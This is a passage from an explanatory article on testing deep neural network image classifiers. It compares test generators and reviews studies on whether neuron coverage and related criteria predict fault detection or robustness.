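The clearest example is Sinvad's result on SVHN. People recognised 90% of its images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, so the network's supposed error was usually not an error. These percentages are rough because each generator supplied only 100 images for each digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet, all the seeds for a dataset came from one class, and Riccio and Tonella left out images on which their two assessors disagreed. They also ran DeepXplore on one network instead of several.

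Before reporting an error count from any of these generators, a tester should have people label a random sample of the misclassified images without seeing the expected labels. If they give 60 of 100 sampled images the expected label, then about 600 of 1,000 counted errors are real.

### The routes compared

| Route | Cost | Oracle | Size of change | Errors it is best at finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
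| Adversarial search, such as PGD | Tens to thousands of gradient steps per image | Label of the clean image, within a budget | Usually too small to notice | Wrong labels very close to a clean image |
| DeepXplore | Gradients through several networks, which someone must train | Disagreement among the networks | Visible, within a constraint | Errors that the other networks don't share |
| DeepTest | Many transformed images, no gradients | The network's answer to the original image, with some tolerance | Visible | Sensitivity to weather, blur and camera position |
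| TensorFuzz | Many random changes, no gradients | A check for undefined results, or another version of the network | Set by the tester | Numerical faults and disagreement between versions |
| DeepHunter | Many random changes, no gradients | Label of the seed | Limited to preserve the label | Wrong labels with unusual activations |
| ADAPT | 10 minutes to an hour per seed in its tests | Label of the seed | Small | Many different wrong labels for one seed |
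| ImageNet-C | 75 corrupted versions of each photograph, no search | Label of the original photograph | Visible, at five levels | Poor average accuracy under common corruptions |
| Generative models | Training or adapting a generator, plus human checks | Label of the seed or the requested class | No fixed limit | Errors on new images that vary in meaningful ways |

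## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

DeepXplore and many later generators try to raise coverage on the assumption that a test suite that exercises more of a network will expose more of its faults. Pei and colleagues also relied on this assumption when they inferred from the low coverage of adversarial images that these images cannot expose different types of error. Since 2019, several groups have tested the assumption, mostly by building many test suites and checking whether those with higher coverage expose more errors.

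### What coverage needs in order to work

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why coverage helps with ordinary programs. Inputs that run the same part of a program tend to either all cause an error or all run correctly, so one test can stand in for the rest. High coverage also requires varied tests, which reach unusual cases that may reveal rare errors. Li and colleagues see no obvious structure in a neural network that would group inputs by whether they cause errors, as a program's branches tend to.

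In the four-pixel network with five sections per neuron, the first clean image and its adversarial version fall in the same sections. A suite that contains only the clean image therefore covers all of those sections but misses the error.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this is normal. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the regions that coverage criteria define, while the available natural images were very sparse. If nearly every region contains errors, a tester can find one without reaching a new region. The paper suggests that coverage-guided tools find errors because they search for adversarial images, not because they raise coverage. DeepXplore's results fit this view, since it found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements with the coverage term added.

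### Comparing suites of equal size

Adding almost any images can raise coverage, so it is easy to credit adversarial images with an increase that clean images would also have produced. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) showed this with ResNet-20 in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*. A set of 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images scored 58.53% on k-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images to this set raised the score to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more clean images instead raised it to 64.50%.

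They therefore compared suites of the same size. They used six networks that classify images, two that steer a car and one that recognises speech. For each network and attack, they built 500 suites of 1,000 inputs each, mixing clean and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They then calculated the rank correlation between a suite's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. A correlation of 1 would mean that coverage always rises with that share, and −1 would mean that it always falls. The table shows some of the results for image classifiers.

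| Network and data | Attack | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Strong activation | Surprise (likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | −0.34 | −0.33 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
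| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.01 |

Criteria that count neurons or sections rarely had a positive correlation of 0.4 or more. K-multisection coverage reached that level in only 1 of 29 combinations of network and attack, and its correlation was negative in 13. Strong-activation coverage did best, reaching it in 5. Sign-sign coverage, a stricter criterion that requires pairs of neurons to switch together, had a correlation of −0.54 in a smaller experiment on VGG-16.

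Strong-activation coverage did much better on ResNet-20 with FGSM than with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences to FGSM's larger changes, which more easily push activations beyond their training range. This criterion may therefore reflect the size of the perturbation more than the error it causes.

Surprise coverage based on likelihood was more promising, with correlations of at least 0.4 for five of the nine networks. But it failed on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it was very sensitive to its upper bound. When Chen and colleagues lowered the bound to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation for ResNet-20 under the Carlini-Wagner attack fell from 0.68 to −0.86, probably because many adversarial images now scored above the bound and filled no bucket, so suites with more of them had lower coverage.

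A rank correlation can also miss a real effect. If clean and adversarial images reached partly different regions, so that an even mix covered more than either kind alone, coverage would rise and then fall as the share of adversarial images grew. The correlation could then be close to zero even though adding some adversarial images had increased coverage.

Chen and colleagues also built suites from clean inputs only and counted the network's ordinary mistakes. The correlation between coverage and mistakes was below 0.4 for all 61 combinations of network and criterion, and it was not significant for 45 of them. The researchers point out that such mistakes are scarce. LeNet-5 misclassifies 1.32% of the test set, so a suite of 1,000 digits contains about 13 errors, which can hardly affect the coverage produced by the other 987. The result shows that a tester cannot pick out the clean suite with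 more errors by comparing coverage, though it doesn't prove that misclassified images activate the same neurons as other images.

### Raising coverage during an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested coverage as a goal for generating tests. They modified PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack by adding a term that penalises uneven activations within a layer. The modified attacks therefore favour changes to an image that activate less active neurons as well as change the label. They varied the term's weight from 0 to 100,000 and produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each, using six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car. At a threshold of 0.2, the average suite's coverage rose by about 17% of its starting value.

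They then calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the attack's success rate for each of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. Only 2 correlations were strongly positive (0.7 or more), 33 were negative, and for 8 combinations they could not calculate one. Both strongly positive correlations came from one fully connected MNIST network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. For the same network and attack at a threshold of 0, the correlation was −0.67, so a tester could reach opposite conclusions by changing the threshold. ResNet56 was an exception, with moderate positive correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 under both attacks at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5.

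Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising neuron coverage is likely to harm error detection. The 64 correlations support a weaker conclusion, that coverage and error detection have no dependable relationship. More than half of the correlations were weak, and they discount those that were not statistically significant.

Their more direct evidence is that average attack success fell as the weight on even activations rose:

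| Weight on even activations | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

Attack success can be expected to fall somewhat whenever a search has a second goal. It would probably have fallen too if the extra term had rewarded blue pixels. The table is therefore good evidence against using coverage as a goal when the tester wants as many adversarial images as possible. It is weaker evidence about suites whose coverage is high for other reasons, such as a wider choice of clean images. Harel-Canada and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that they found a lack of correlation but that neuron coverage is not necessarily useless.

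Some of the successes may not be errors either. The PGD budgets were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget allowed a change of about 25 brightness steps. According to Tramèr and colleagues, perturbations of that size to CIFAR-10 images can reliably fool people.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured whether the images stayed natural, using two automatic scores from research on image generators. The Inception Score is high if a standard network confidently recognises one class in each image and many classes across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares that network's activations on the altered and original images. Higher coverage correlated strongly with more natural images in only 1 of 64 results, and the correlation was negative in 44. Dola and colleagues similarly found that invalid images raised DeepXplore's coverage.

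Higher coverage didn't reliably lead to a wider variety of predicted labels either. The correlation between the two was strong and positive in 3 of 64 results and negative in 21. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for higher coverage pushes images towards those classes and can reduce the variety of labels.

### Coverage and the robustness of the network

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks instead of test suites. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each one with FGSM, the saliency-map attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They then retrained each network three times, each time adding the adversarial images from a different attack, for a total of 100 networks including the originals. The experiment took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

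They measured coverage on the original test images and estimated robustness in two ways. The CLEVER score estimates a distance around an image within which no adversarial example exists. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation among all the criteria was a weak one between strong-activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

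This result cannot show whether a better test suite finds more errors, because every network for a dataset was tested on the same images. If one network scores 60% and another 40%, the difference comes from the networks, not from the thoroughness of the tests. The result does show that a high score on a standard test set is not a sign of a robust network.

The retraining experiment is closer to how testers hope to use coverage. Dong and colleagues compared how much the adversarial images added to coverage with how much retraining on them improved robustness. They found no positive correlation for any criterion, and a negative one between top-k coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. But they made the adversarial images before retraining and did not attack the network again as its weights changed. Successful adversarial training repeats the attack throughout, so their method may have been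 too weak to improve robustness much with any set of images.

They offer a further explanation that applies to testing generally. When a test reveals a bug in a program, a programmer can find and correct the faulty lines. But retraining a network changes weights throughout it, so the result is more like a new network than a repaired one. Even a test suite that exposes many errors may therefore fail to improve the network as a tester expects.

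### What counts as a fault

Most of these experiments count adversarial images, or the wrong labels they cause, as faults. A thousand altered digits that the network mislabels for one reason therefore count a thousand times as much as a single image that reveals a separate weakness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether different errors had the same cause, because this would take a lot of manual work. Whether coverage helps to find more kinds of error therefore remains largely untested, although Lee and colleagues took a step towards testing it by counting distinct wrong labels.

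Kim and colleagues argue for a broader notion of faults. Developers also make mistakes in training code and choose bad training settings, and these mistakes can harm a network without making it especially vulnerable to small perturbations. In mutation testing, a tester imitates such mistakes by making copies of a network, each with a deliberate mistake in how it was built or trained. The tester then counts how many of these mutants a test suite can distinguish from the original.

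Kim and colleagues used the tool DeepCrime to make 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network. The clean test set detected 44 of them. They then perturbed the test images towards an error, stopping before the original network's label changed, and this set detected 46. The difference is small and the experiment preliminary. Still, it affects how to interpret Yuan and colleagues' earlier finding that many criteria give high scores to perturbed images that cause no errors. Such images lie close to the network's decision boundaries, so they may reveal when a later version has shifted a boundary, even if they show nothing wrong with the current one.

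According to Kim and colleagues, no comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks exists yet. Until one does, they recommend evaluating coverage criteria using mutants and a series of test suites, each containing the one before. A useful criterion should respond as the suites become better at detecting faults.

### Coverage as a measure of breadth

Kim and colleagues also argue that coverage shouldn't be judged by whether it is higher for tests that reveal faults. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a crash reveals a fault, but it usually covers less code than a full set of routine tests that all pass. A tester needs both, because a program that handles unusual inputs can still fail on common ones.

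The same is true of the four-pixel network. The adversarial image (0.47, 0.47, 0.53, 0.47) alone reveals an error but activates only two of the four hidden neurons. The three images from the earlier neuron coverage example activate all four but reveal no error if a person labels all three A. A correlation between coverage and errors would count the three-image suite against the criterion, even though the criterion correctly measured it as broader.

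This defence is sound, but accepting it means giving up the claim that made coverage attractive in DeepXplore. It also doesn't explain why a tester should want breadth. Varied activations are useful only if they correspond to varied situations in which the network could be wrong, and a generator can produce varied activations with images that nobody would recognise.

Researchers have similar doubts about code coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a study by Inozemtseva and colleagues that found only a low to moderate correlation between a test suite's code coverage and the number of defects it detects, once the number of tests was held fixed. Code coverage still reliably helps programmers find code that their tests miss. Whether neuron coverage is as useful depends on what a neuron does.

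### Whether a neuron is a unit of logic

A programmer can read what a line of code means, but Li and colleagues say that nobody has a workable neuron-level interpretation of how networks behave on individual inputs, so networks are black boxes even though every step of the calculation is visible. Research on superposition suggests that features are directions across several neurons and that one neuron takes part in many features. If so, criteria that score each neuron separately can miss the combination that matters, as in Pei and colleagues' example of the clown's red nose.

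Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, describe a dilemma for criteria based on activations. A coarse criterion such as neuron coverage reaches its maximum after a few inputs and misses some of the network's logic, while a fine one requires a huge number of inputs, many of which lead to nearly the same decision in nearly the same way. *NPC* concludes that a criterion should count different ways of reaching a decision.

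In a ReLU network, a neuron that is uncovered at a threshold of zero has output zero for every test image, as h3 did in the earlier example. The tests therefore provide no evidence about its outgoing weights. This does not hold at a threshold of 0.75, because an uncovered neuron may still have influenced every answer.

### Criteria based on decisions

Neuron path coverage, which Xie and colleagues propose, works backwards from the score of the class the network chose. In each layer, it divides the whole score among the neurons according to their contributions. The neurons with the largest shares in each layer form a critical path.

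We can apply the idea to the hidden layer of the four-pixel network. We keep only the largest contributor, and use the margin as the score for A and the negative of the margin as the score for B.

| Image | Label | Contributions to the chosen label | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.44) | A | h1: 1.5, h2: −1.38 | h1 |
| (0.47, 0.47, 0.53, 0.47) | B | h1: −1.41, h2: 1.47 | h2 |
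| (1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2) | B | h1: −2.1, h2: 0.6, h3: 1.6 | h3 |

The adversarial image in the second row activates the same neurons as the clean one but takes a different path. The distant image in the third row takes a path different from both, which reflects the different cause of its error. A larger suite might already contain an ordinary image of class B that uses the path through h2, so adding the adversarial image might not raise that suite's score.

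A full network has too many paths to count individually. Xie and colleagues group the paths of training images that receive the same label and merge each group into one typical path. They then measure how far each test image's path lies from the typical ones. One version compares which neurons are on the path, and another compares those neurons' activations.

To check that the paths matter, Xie and colleagues blocked the outputs of the neurons on them, which changed the network's predictions in 98.9% of cases on average. This shows that the neurons are important as a group, but not that each path is a separate piece of reasoning. More relevant to testers, they also report that path coverage could distinguish between test suites of equal size that contained different numbers of natural errors. Earlier criteria had failed to do this, so the result is stronger evidence than another comparison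 of adversarial and clean images. However, Xie and colleagues developed the method themselves, so it still needs an independent test like the one Chen and colleagues gave earlier criteria.

Other recent criteria also don't count all neurons equally. Importance-driven coverage selects the neurons in a layer that contribute most to decisions. A 2023 criterion by Dola and colleagues uses a VAE to describe each image by a few features, then measures how many combinations of those features a test suite contains, without using the classifier's neurons. Kim and colleagues say that this criterion correlates strongly with fault detection, which suggests that variety in the images may be a better guide to finding faults than variety in the activations.

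NLC, which measures how activations vary together, did best in its developers' comparison. It was the only criterion to rank 10,000 clean images above 1,000 perturbed ones that caused no errors. Kim and colleagues object that this ranking is correct only if coverage should increase with the number of errors, which is the disputed assumption. They have no such objection to the experiments in which NLC guided a test generator.

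### Choosing tests by the network's uncertainty

A tester who wants to find errors among many unlabelled images can more simply label the ones the network is least sure about. *DeepGini* scores each image by subtracting the sum of its squared class probabilities from 1. An image with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 0.04, while one with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 scores 0.66, so the tester would label the second image first. *DeepGini* reports that this order found errors sooner than orders based on coverage. The method needs only the network's outputs, and it scores each image separately, so the size of the suite does not affect the score.

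The weakness of ranking inputs by the network's uncertainty is that confident errors end up at the bottom of the list, and PGD produces many of them. The top of the list may also be repetitive, for instance if most of it is photographs to which the network gives similar scores for cat and dog.

Testers can also use individual surprise scores to look for faults. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that many adversarial images had higher surprise scores than clean ones, but surprise coverage barely reflected the difference because the adversarial scores were so similar that they fell into a few buckets. A tester could still have found those images by sorting all the images by score.

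A network's uncertainty can also help to estimate its accuracy with few labels, the problem Li and colleagues set out to solve. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 unlabelled scans and can label only 200. The network is confident about 9,000 of them and gets 99% right, and it is unsure about the other 1,000 and gets 60% right, so its true accuracy is 95.1%. Labelling 200 random scans gives an estimate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Labelling 130 confident and 70 unsure scans, then weighting each group by its size, reduces the standard error to 1.0 point.

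The gain depends on how well the network's confidence predicts its accuracy. If both groups were 95.1% accurate, the same split would give a standard error of 1.7 points, which is worse than choosing at random. Li and colleagues found that sampling by confidence worked very well when a network suited the new data and much less well when it did not. This is a serious drawback, because a possible poor fit to new data is a main reason for testing.

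Their alternative uses the activations of the last hidden layer. It divides each neuron's range into sections, much as k-multisection coverage does, and chooses a sample in which the sections occur about as often as they do among all the unlabelled images. In tests on LeNet, VGG and ResNet networks, this needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision. Activations can therefore be useful for choosing tests, but the aim here is to represent the images the network will be given. A suite built to reach every section would overrepresent the rare ones.

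### What a tester can conclude from a coverage figure

The table assumes that the tester measured coverage with the same settings throughout.

| Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Some ReLU neurons output zero for every test image | The tests show nothing about those neurons' outgoing weights | Those weights are wrong, or realistic images would use them |
| One suite scores higher than another of the same size | It reached more of whatever the criterion counts | It contains more errors, or more kinds of error |
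| A suite reaches 100% | The criterion can't measure any further improvement | The network has been tested thoroughly |
| Adversarial images score no higher than clean ones | They reach no more of what the criterion counts | They cannot reveal errors that clean images miss |
| Coverage rises when a tester adds generated images | The new images produce activations the old ones did not | The images are valid, or retraining on them will make the network more robust |

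A list of uncovered neurons is most useful for choosing further tests. The tester can search a large collection of realistic images for ones that activate those neurons, have people label them, and compare the labels with the network's answers. This shows whether the network classifies those images correctly, which coverage does not measure. If no realistic image activates a neuron, creating an unrealistic one just to raise coverage is unlikely to be worth the effort.
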